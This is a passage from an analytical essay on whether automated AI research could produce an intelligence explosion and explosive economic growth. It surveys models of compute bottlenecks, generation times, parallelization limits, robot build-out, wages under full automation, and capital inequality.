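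Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from scaling up a few such changes. If so, past efficiency figures overstate what AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. A company with a fixed number of chips would have no reason to look for algorithms it couldn't run, and no way to test them. Its AI researchers might instead find ways to do more with small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift "directed technical change".

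The reply weakens the case that a fixed supply of chips would stop progress, because the 1.5-fold figure comes from years when the richest companies had little reason to improve small runs. But it doesn't show how fast progress would be if those companies tried to improve them. The 2.5-fold figure doesn't show this either, because researchers measured it while the largest runs were still growing.

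### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and propose controlled experiments to measure how much progress depends on compute.

The most direct experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they improve the software. The results should depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose some teams get a tenth of the usual compute but keep the same staff. If labour and compute have equal weights and progress is proportional to research effort, these teams would make 46 per cent of the usual progress with an elasticity of 2.58, 32 per cent with an elasticity of 1, and 10 per cent with an elasticity of zero. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human researchers with AI agents to reduce the cost.

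Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in progressively larger ones. If most do, researchers can do most of their testing with little computing power. Ho and Whitfill would also vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If most of it comes from data, they would think an explosion less likely, though AI might also learn to produce and filter data.

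The essay acknowledges that testing an algorithm at the leading scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. In a comment on the essay, a reader questions whether such experiments are feasible and suggests studying what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty learning continually or from few examples. That study would help show when AI could automate the research, but not how much a lack of chips would slow the research afterwards.

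### A minimum time for each generation

The equations in most takeoff models treat progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

In Solomonoff's toy case, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. Infinitely many fit into four years because the time for each one falls towards zero. The table adds a minimum time for each generation and assumes that every generation doubles A, which starts at 1.

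| Shortest possible generation | A after four years | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | |
| One day | 2,048 | about 10^110 times |
| One month | 64 | 4,096 times |
| Six months | 16 | 4 times |

Any minimum length for a generation, however short, prevents the singularity, because growth in this example becomes exponential once generations stop getting shorter. Growth can still be extremely fast, as the figure for one day shows, and some other limit would stop it long before a year had passed.

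Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. If progress were continuous, at a rate of A² per year, A would reach infinity after one year. But if each generation takes a year, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A doubles about every 34 days on average during the fifth year and every 17 days during the sixth. The doubling time falls towards zero, but A is still finite after any number of years, so a shrinking doubling time doesn't imply a singularity.

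Ord proves a general theorem for progress in steps. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. If T_n is the length of the nth generation and ΔA_n is the gain it brings, A has a singularity if and only if

ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n = ∞

If only finitely many generations fit before a given date, A is still finite on that date because each generation adds a finite amount. If infinitely many fit but their gains have a finite total, A never exceeds that total. If infinitely many fit and their gains have an infinite total, A passes every finite level before that date.

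Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, all the generations together take about 101 years. A then reaches infinity within that time even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it.

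Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but such short loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Designing a better way to pretrain models takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest details on chips, could take decades.

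He therefore finds it plausible that progress will go through several phases. At first it is exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and it eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit on capability.

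People living through this path might notice little difference between it and a singularity. In the earlier example with r = 2, ten doublings took 3.3 years. If each generation doubles A and none can take less than three months, the same thousandfold gain takes 4.1 years. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human progress each year.

His theorem also implies that finding r above or below 1 today is only partial evidence about whether there will be a singularity, because that depends on the whole future path of A. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

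### Retraining from scratch

If developers have to train each new model from scratch, training may account for much of the generation time. Eth and Davidson replied that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Four 30-fold gains like the one in their example, each cutting training time to a third, would reduce a three-month training run to about a day. Together, these gains would amount to an 810,000-fold improvement in efficiency. That is almost six factors of ten, close to the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for how far AI could improve.

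Ord agrees that this would produce a singularity if developers could repeat it indefinitely and training times fell fast enough, but he expects training times to reach a lower limit, which would end that period of growth. Eth and Davidson don't claim that the improvements could go on forever, so they and Ord disagree less than it seems. Eth and Davidson ask whether retraining would prevent several years of progress from happening in one year, while Ord asks whether the acceleration could continue without end. Retraining could rule out a singularity and still allow the faster scenarios in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

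Training is also only part of a generation. If it takes three months out of five, making it instantaneous still leaves two months for everything else. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the whole delay between an improvement and its effect on later research, including the time it takes to test and deploy the new system. He uses a number R, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, to compare how much each gain in capability helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one cycle to the next. More chips or researchers can make them grow faster, but the growth rate can't exceed

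ln R / τ

where τ is the delay. If R is 2 and the delay is half a year, a small extra gain can at most double every six months, however large the research effort is.

Burtsev assumed the half-year delay and most of the other numbers in his scenarios. In the fastest scenario, AI takes about five months to get from human-level general ability to far beyond it, compared with 72 years without feedback. This shows that a very fast takeoff is possible in this model even with a delay of several months, though it isn't a forecast.

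### How many researchers can work at once

More researchers can shorten each generation only if they can work in parallel. The Jones equation accounts for duplicated effort through λ, but it sets no limit on how much a larger workforce can speed things up. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, enough to do a year's research in just over two hours. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

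Trammell attributes the limit in AI research to two causes. Training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once without making any single experiment faster. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for anything that helps more researchers work together usefully, such as Anthropic's tools for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for using them together.

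The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps pace with research inputs, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

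Unlike Ord's minimum generation time, Trammell's limit can keep moving, so it doesn't always rule out a singularity. The limit also affects how economists should interpret estimates of r. If efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, both the conventional model and Trammell's rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. If efficiency has grown faster, the conventional model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model one may or may not occur.

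He expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, because copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. He also points out that AI could speed up research in ways other than enlarging the workforce. Each system could become more intelligent, and developers might eventually make AI researchers more varied in their thinking than a human team. At present they are much less varied, so copies tend to share the same biases.

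Nobody has measured the limit well. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before agents start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools allow larger groups.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise a related METR study from July 2026 that used the same problem. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly as spending rose. The result suggests that paying for more AI labour soon stops helping on this task. But the agents' progress curve comes from a single run. METR also varied spending rather than the number of agents,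 so the agents may have run out of ideas rather than reached a limit on working in parallel.

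## From faster AI research to a faster economy

A software-only explosion would produce better AI systems. Those systems would increase the output of houses, electricity or medical care only if they could also do the work involved, and if someone built the machines for the physical part.

### When software accelerates and output doesn't

Cunningham and colleagues work out when an acceleration in narrow capabilities, the ones that improve algorithms, would carry over to the broad ones that raise output. Call the percentage rise in broad capability that follows a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, the pass-through. Then

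growth of broad capability = pass-through × growth of A

Broad capability accelerates only if the growth rate of A rises by a larger proportion than the pass-through falls. In the notation of the Jones equation, their condition becomes

λ − β + e > 0

where e is the percentage change in the pass-through when A rises by 1 per cent. Without e, this is the usual condition for a software-only explosion, r above 1. If e is negative enough, software explodes while broad capability slows down.

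In the earlier case with r = 2, each doubling of A makes A grow 1.41 times as fast. If the pass-through falls by a quarter with each doubling, growth in broad capability still speeds up slightly, because 1.41 × 0.75 is 1.06. If the pass-through halves each time, growth in broad capability slows from the start. With a pass-through that halves from an initial value of 1, broad capability never exceeds 2.7 times its starting level, even though A goes to infinity within 3.4 years.

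The pass-through might fall if more computing power is enough to make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, but other kinds of work require data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the real division is less clean. An AI system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost any job. They also think the pass-through to Epoch's capability index has been roughly constant, but the index measures performance on tests, so this is little evidence about output.

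AI has had little measured effect on output so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue that such data can't refute the idea of a sudden takeoff, because one that starts in research would give little warning in economic statistics. That is fair, but it also means the statistics won't provide evidence for the idea until very late.

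Output may also grow unevenly even if AI improves smoothly. Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that firms usually adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. Productivity then rises quickly in that part of the economy and soon levels off, as he says happened with electric power and computer-controlled machines.

### If AI could do every job

At the opposite extreme, Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft post from 2026, supposes that AI can do everything any person can do, including physical work through a robot. He starts with 100 million AI workers in the United States, roughly the number of H100-class chips he expects to exist worldwide in 2030, and assumes that the effective labour force then doubles about every year. His equation is the standard one for national output:

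output = technology × labour^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

If labour doubles while technology and capital stay fixed, output rises by 59 per cent (a factor of 2^(2/3)). Capital then grows too, because people invest part of the extra output. The table assumes they invest a fifth of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and the economy starts with capital worth three years of output.

| Years of doubling labour | Output with fixed capital (start = 1) | Output with growing capital | Growth in that year, with growing capital |
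|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 60% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 64% |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 73% |
| 10 | 102 | 275 | 94% |

Cunningham writes that output would "pretty soon" be doubling every year. With this much investment, it takes about a decade to get close.

The table overstates growth in the first few years, because the labour force includes people, whose number doesn't double. Suppose 100 million AI workers join an American labour force of 165 million, and the number of AI workers then doubles every year. Total labour grows by 38 per cent in the first year, and output by 24 per cent with fixed capital. By the fifth year, output growth reaches 54 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the number of AI workers keeps doubling whatever the chips and robots cost.

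Cunningham adds that technology would improve 20 times as fast if the number of researchers grew by 100 per cent a year instead of 5 per cent. With the r of one-third that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, the long-run growth of technology would rise about 16-fold, from 1.6 to 26 per cent a year. Technology would take time to reach that rate, since the rule applies only once growth has settled down.

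One objection is that firms take decades to adopt new technology. Cunningham replies that even if actual output closed half its gap with potential output only every 20 years, the gap would be so large that output would soon grow very fast. This depends heavily on how one measures the gap. Suppose potential output doubles every year and firms close 3.4 per cent of the gap each year. If the gap is measured in absolute terms, output is 2.9 times its starting level after five years and 68 times after ten. If it is measured proportionally (in logarithms), output is only 1.4 times its starting level after five years and 3.2 times after ten. The absolute measure suits an economy where firms that adopt AI can expand without the rest, while the proportional measure is closer to one where they still depend on suppliers that haven't adopted it. Output eventually approaches yearly doubling under both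 measures, but this takes decades under the proportional one.

Like Bayesian Investor, Cunningham traces most of his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to the date when AI will be able to do everything.

### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek sort growth models by what AI automates. The simplest case is production, where machines can do all the work of making goods, including more machines. Output then depends mainly on the number of machines and how much each one produces in a year. If each machine produces half its value in a year and its owners reinvest 40 per cent of that, the stock of machines grows by 20 per cent a year, before subtracting wear, even without new technology.

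If the machines also improve, the growth rate keeps rising, which economists call double-exponential growth. The rise can be slow. If machines improve by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate goes from 20 per cent to about 24 per cent after ten years and takes 35 years to double.

Rapid growth is possible even if people are still needed to make consumer goods, as long as machines can make more machines. In one such case, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which capital grows. If the fraction is one-third and the stock of machines grows by 30 per cent a year, consumption grows by about 10 per cent a year. If capital and labour are harder to substitute for each other than in this case, the scarcity of labour limits consumption however many machines there are.

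If AI automates research alone, production still needs people. With an r of one-third and a constant population, better technology doesn't lead to enough extra research to sustain exponential growth. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, automating research raises technology's long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

But a rapid surge could come first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock has doubled about every ten months. They think the surge might bring forward the automation of production, so a temporary acceleration could have permanent effects. They also allow that research alone could produce explosive growth if r is above 1, though a lack of real-world information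 might limit it, since even a very large number of virtual researchers may need data that only economic activity can generate.

Growth is most explosive when both research and production are automated. More output funds more research, which improves technology and raises output again, and neither step depends on the number of people. If machines can fully replace labour in production, growth is hyperbolic for any r.

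Land and minerals could weaken this result. Suppose AI automates production, and natural resources keep a constant share of national income. Long-run growth is then

growth of technology / share of natural resources

Technology that improves by 1 per cent a year supports growth of 20 per cent a year if the share is 5 per cent, slightly above the actual figure, but only 5 per cent a year if the share is 20 per cent.

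If AI automates research as well, growth is hyperbolic as long as r is greater than natural resources' share of income. With an r of one-third, the acceleration would stop only if that share rose above a third. Trammell and Korinek note that the share isn't rising noticeably at present, and that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

| What AI automates | Long-run growth |
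|---|---|
| Production, with no fixed resources | The growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every date |
| Production, with a constant resource share of 5% | Constant, at 20 times the growth rate of technology |
| Research alone, r below 1 | A temporary surge, then growth that depends on population |
| Research alone, r above 1 | Hyperbolic |
| Both, with r above the resource share | Hyperbolic until some resource becomes scarce |

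A constant resource share is an assumption. If a resource becomes hard to replace, its share rises as everything else gets more plentiful, and eventually it limits output. Estimates tend to show that firms can't easily replace energy and other resources over short periods but can do so more easily over long ones. An economy that doubles every year has little time to adjust, so the long-run estimates are less reassuring for it than for an economy that grows slowly.

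### Growth rates from machine labour

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) works out growth rates for such an economy using deliberately conservative assumptions. He gives labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He also assumes that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

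Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do human jobs at a competitive price, labour's exponent of 0.25 moves to computers, and growth becomes

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / 0.23 = 0.45

where 0.35 is the yearly fall in computer prices, as a continuous rate. Growth of 45 per cent a year means doubling every 18 months. If customers insist on people for some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, doubling takes 27 months.

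Nearly all of this growth comes from the falling price of computers. Putting other rates into Hanson's formula gives

| Computer prices halve every | Economic growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 45% |
| 4 years | 25% |
| 10 years | 12% |
| never | 4.3% |

In Hanson's model, growth would be no faster than before if computers stopped getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek get much more growth from automation without cheaper computers because their model leaves only 5 per cent of income to fixed resources, while Hanson's leaves 23 per cent to inputs that don't grow.

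Hanson also tried letting technology improve with production experience. In that version, reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there was no steady growth rate. He used the less dramatic version for his main results.

Hanson cited his own projection from historical growth. Its median estimate was that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He said the uncertainty was large, and the change hasn't happened. His Overcoming Bias post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* describes three eras of human growth, with doubling times of about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. This kind of projection therefore relies on only two past transitions, which are weak evidence about the timing or speed of a third.

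Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 per cent. Measuring from the peak excludes recoveries from a disaster. They then work out how cheap an AI worker has to be. With no improvement in technology, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

cost per AI worker is below $150,000 × s^(10/7)

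where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate the cost at $15,000, by dividing the brain's estimated computation by the amount of computing a dollar buys. At that price, people need to save about a fifth of output, which many Western countries have done.

The $15,000 covers an AI mind but not a robot body. If a body brought the total to $45,000, the same saving rate would give growth of roughly 14 per cent a year, and people would have to save 43 per cent of output to reach 30 per cent. But a machine that works day and night could replace several people, which would lower the cost per worker replaced. The largest assumption is that AI software can match the brain's efficiency.

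Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They reviewed nine counterarguments and found that none decisively rules it out, though they consider regulation and scarce inputs real reasons for doubt. They also warn that no one has tested the economic models under conditions close to these. In an earlier review, from 2021, Davidson put the probability at 30 per cent, assuming sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

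More recent models give earlier dates. Trammell and Korinek cite two calibrated models in which AI speeds up its own development: GATE, which Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI in 2025, and *AI 2027*. Both predict that AI could automate nearly all research within several years, with rapid economic growth afterwards. Trammell and Korinek caution that some elements of these models are speculative.

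### Factories that build factories

None of these calculations shows whether real industries could expand so quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, combines American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on each industry's buildings and equipment. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work and that technology stays at its 2017 level. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself.

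Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result, because they make up such a small part of the total.

An economy with capital worth three years of output could grow by at most about 33 per cent a year, doubling every 2.4 years, if it reinvested everything. Binder's economy grows faster because it produces machinery, materials and energy instead of the present mix of goods and services, and doesn't have to maintain that mix. His figure is therefore a maximum, for an economy that puts all its output into growth. If its owners reinvested half the output and consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

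The transition would also be slower. In Binder's simulations, existing factories first have to produce the machine tools and robots, and total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases of an industrial explosion: AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally machines manufacture things with atomic precision. Binder's estimate belongs to the second phase. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Such growth couldn't last long on Earth. If energy use doubled along with output, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface after about 12 doublings, which would take 12 years at Binder's pace and three months at a doubling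 a week.

### What could slow the build-out

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even if all of today's suppliers of precision reducers (the gears that let small motors move heavy limbs) served only robot makers, they could supply enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

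Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and over 15 million would take unusual luck. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, though he counts robots of every shape, not just humanoids. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, so their figures describe the beginning of an industrial explosion and don't limit how fast it could later become. For comparison, wartime demand raised the yearly growth of American fighter production from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but building an American synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

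Construction delays matter more if they affect every new plant than if they occur once. Suppose an economy would double every year if new capital started working immediately. A single five-year delay at the start postpones the explosion by five years but doesn't slow it. If every new plant has to wait two years for permits and construction, the doubling time rises to two years, and with a five-year wait it rises to about three.

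In Binder's account, energy and minerals would also slow growth but not stop it. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so higher mining costs would have little effect at first. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold. At today's costs, choosing solar, batteries and nuclear power over fossil fuels would mean output doubled roughly every two years instead of every year.

Regulation is harder to model. Binder argues that some country would always allow the robots, and that the others would have to follow or fall behind. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly think that lasting restrictions would need worldwide coordination, which may be infeasible. But local opposition can still slow the build-out. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A country that went ahead alone would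 also need chips and machine tools, many of which it would have to import.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand for goods could absorb at least three doublings. Cunningham accepts that people might still pay extra for human teachers, therapists or babysitters, but argues that this affects how much income goes to labour, while the output of everything else can keep doubling.

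Binder makes a similar argument about tasks that machines can't do. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before workers run short, because everyone who used to do the other 19 can switch to the last one. This assumes that they can learn the remaining task, and Trammell and Korinek point out that a skill most workers can't acquire would act as a fixed resource, like land.

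Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP, because the prices needed would change drastically as goods became extremely cheap. As in Baumol's cost disease, strong demand for human services could also keep GDP growth far below the growth of physical output. Suppose the quantity of manufactured goods doubles every year while human services don't grow. If people spend half their money on each, GDP grows by about 41 per cent a year. If goods become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, GDP grows by about 7 per cent a year.

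## The view that people survive as owners and workers

Most growth models of the world after an intelligence explosion assume that people are still alive, own property and buy what the economy produces. The case for this assumption is that nothing in the economics of automation kills people or takes their property. Workers replaced by machines keep their votes and any houses or shares they own, and most of what they buy gets cheaper. People may even keep earning wages, because computing power always has other uses, and work done by people leaves more of it for those uses.

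### Wages at the cost of a machine

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) has the most careful treatment of wages. It assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. It might take a vast amount to make up for a therapist's human touch, for example, but the paper assumes the amount is finite.

Restrepo divides work into essential, or "bottleneck", work and non-essential, or "supplementary", work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

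Machines do every kind of essential work in the end. Suppose they generate electricity while people make deliveries. As computing power grows, electricity becomes more plentiful but the number of deliveries stays the same, so an extra delivery becomes more and more valuable. Eventually that delivery is worth more than the computing power a machine would need to make it, and firms use machines for deliveries too. The same happens with every essential task, because each needs only a finite amount of computing power.

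People can go on making deliveries, but the economy no longer depends on them. An hour of human work now saves the computing power that a machine would have used instead. If all work is essential, output becomes

output = v × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and v is the output from one unit of computing power. Labour and computing power now add to each other, whatever the relation between them was before. Once Q is much larger than H, doubling Q nearly doubles output.

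Wages follow from this equation. No employer pays a person more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, and competition between employers stops the wage from falling below that. People who do non-essential work that machines haven't taken over earn less than a machine would cost, because otherwise firms would automate the job.

Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). The table sets total wages to 1 and shows what happens as computing power grows.

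| Computing power, relative to what would replace all workers | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 times | 101 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 1,001 | 1 | 0.1% |

The world has not yet reached the first row of the table. If Trammell and Korinek's 10 million virtual researchers kept doubling every ten months, they would outnumber the world's 8 billion people in about eight years.

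Wages can also rise while labour's share disappears. Restrepo extends the model to let AI do scientific research, which raises v. If computing power grows by 30 per cent a year and ideas get harder to find as quickly as Jones and Tonetti assume, his formulas give output growth of 40 per cent a year and wage growth of 10 per cent, so labour's share halves every 2.3 years.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If some workers moved to a region without AI, they could produce what they produced before. Markets in the model already use everyone as productively as possible, so those workers must already be earning at least that much in the AI economy. Individual workers can still lose. A person whose last remaining task suddenly becomes automatable takes an immediate pay cut, because there is no other task to move to. The proof also assumes that computing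 power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, workers in the region without AI have to compete for it with the AI economy, and the guarantee on total wages no longer holds.

### A job at a dollar an hour

If a machine can do a job for one dollar an hour, a person who does it equally well can earn at most $40 for a 40-hour week. For someone who earns $30 an hour today, that pay cut would do no harm if everything also became 30 times cheaper, but cheaper machine labor can't lower the price of land.

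If food and housing cost $100 a week today, with $80 going to labour and equipment and $20 to land and energy, cheap machines would reduce the $80 to $2.67.

| Price of land and energy, in dollars | Weekly cost of food and housing | Left from a $40 wage |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $23 | $17 |
| 1.5 times | $33 | $7 |
| 2 times | $43 | −$3 |
| 5 times | $103 | −$63 |

In this example, land and energy only have to double in price before the wage is too low to live on. That could happen even if their owners' share of national income never rises. If output grows sixtyfold and that share stays constant, the owners receive sixty times as much, measured in goods. If the amount of land and energy in use also stays the same, and goods become 30 times cheaper in dollars, the dollar price of land and energy doubles. An economy that doubles every year would grow sixtyfold in about six years. New energy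 supplies would slow the price rise, and solar power has a great deal of room to grow, but farmland would be harder to add.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) warns of this outcome and defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task. In *Life after work*, a later essay for the company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse. But they expect it to make most people much better off, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. Restrepo similarly notes that the total of wages and land rents would rise even if wages fell. In his model, a worker who owns the land that feeds and houses them is therefore safe, but a tenant may not be.

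### When comparative advantage fails

A more hopeful argument about wages starts from comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by doing what they do best relative to their other options, even if someone else does all of it better. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can use one unit of computing power to provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI system does the engineering, because using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work to get $1,000, and the patient sees the human doctor.

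This argument is consistent with Restrepo's model as long as computing power is scarce enough. Matching the human appointment would take a fifth of a unit of computing power, which could earn $400 in engineering, so it isn't worth replacing the doctor. But as computing power grows, extra engineering may become less valuable. Once a unit earns less than $1,000 in engineering, AI takes over appointments as well, and from then on the doctor can earn only a fifth of the price of a unit per appointment.

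Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI and raises the value of its best uses without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, that value and wages both settle at a constant level. In his extension, technology keeps raising that value. Smith may therefore be right that pay would keep rising, but workers would still earn no more than the cost of the machines that could replace them.

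Neither version guarantees people a living. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone or pay above some minimum. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor vehicle arrived, but their owners had more profitable uses for the land and effort needed to keep them, and most of the horses disappeared.

The condition for people is similar. Suppose the land and energy that keep a person alive for a day could instead run machines that earn $20. Nobody will sell them for less, so a person who earns $8 a day can't buy them. Comparative advantage still gives that person useful work, but the pay doesn't cover food. Smith recognises this danger and cites a precedent from the late nineteenth century, when growing crops for sale elsewhere probably worsened an Indian famine that killed millions.

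Smith thinks this may not happen, because computing power has bottlenecks of its own. For instance, the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. But when he reposted the essay in 2026, he emphasized the condition more and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

### When wealth decides income

If most income comes from machines, it matters who owns them. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

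In the past, machines made workers more productive but couldn't run without them. When the rich accumulated capital, workers became scarce relative to machines, so the return on capital fell and wages rose. This stops happening when machines can replace workers, because the owner of a thousand robots can add another thousand without hiring anyone to operate them.

As labour's share falls, the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The poorest half of Americans own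 1 per cent of listed shares. Much of their wealth is in houses, which don't become more productive as AI improves.

Differences in saving would then widen the gap, and much more quickly in a fast-growing economy. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and live on investment income, with one saving 90 per cent of it and the other 60 per cent. After 30 years, the first family is 1.5 times as rich as the second if returns are 5 per cent a year, and nine times as rich if they are 30 per cent.

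Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their workers more productive. Inheritance would matter more because nobody could work their way up.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could keep wealth from becoming extremely unequal. The tax would have to be worldwide because owners can build their next factory elsewhere. If two countries start with equal capital and investors put all new money into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade at returns of 5 per cent, and within a year at 100 per cent.

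All this concerns relative wealth. Trammell and Patel have since added that absolute wages might be very high even in this world.

### What other economists dispute

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a long way but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. A 100 per cent share would require either that people have no comparative advantage in anything or that capital grows forever relative to labour. For capital to keep growing, each new machine must earn enough to cover its own loss of value and to persuade someone to save instead of spending. Albrecht puts the return needed to persuade savers at 3 to 5 per cent a year. AI could make the loss of value large, because rapid progress makes last year's equipment obsolete. If a chip loses 30 per cent of its value each year, as in a study that Trammell and Patel cite, it must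 earn about $34 a year per $100 invested, however many chips there already are.

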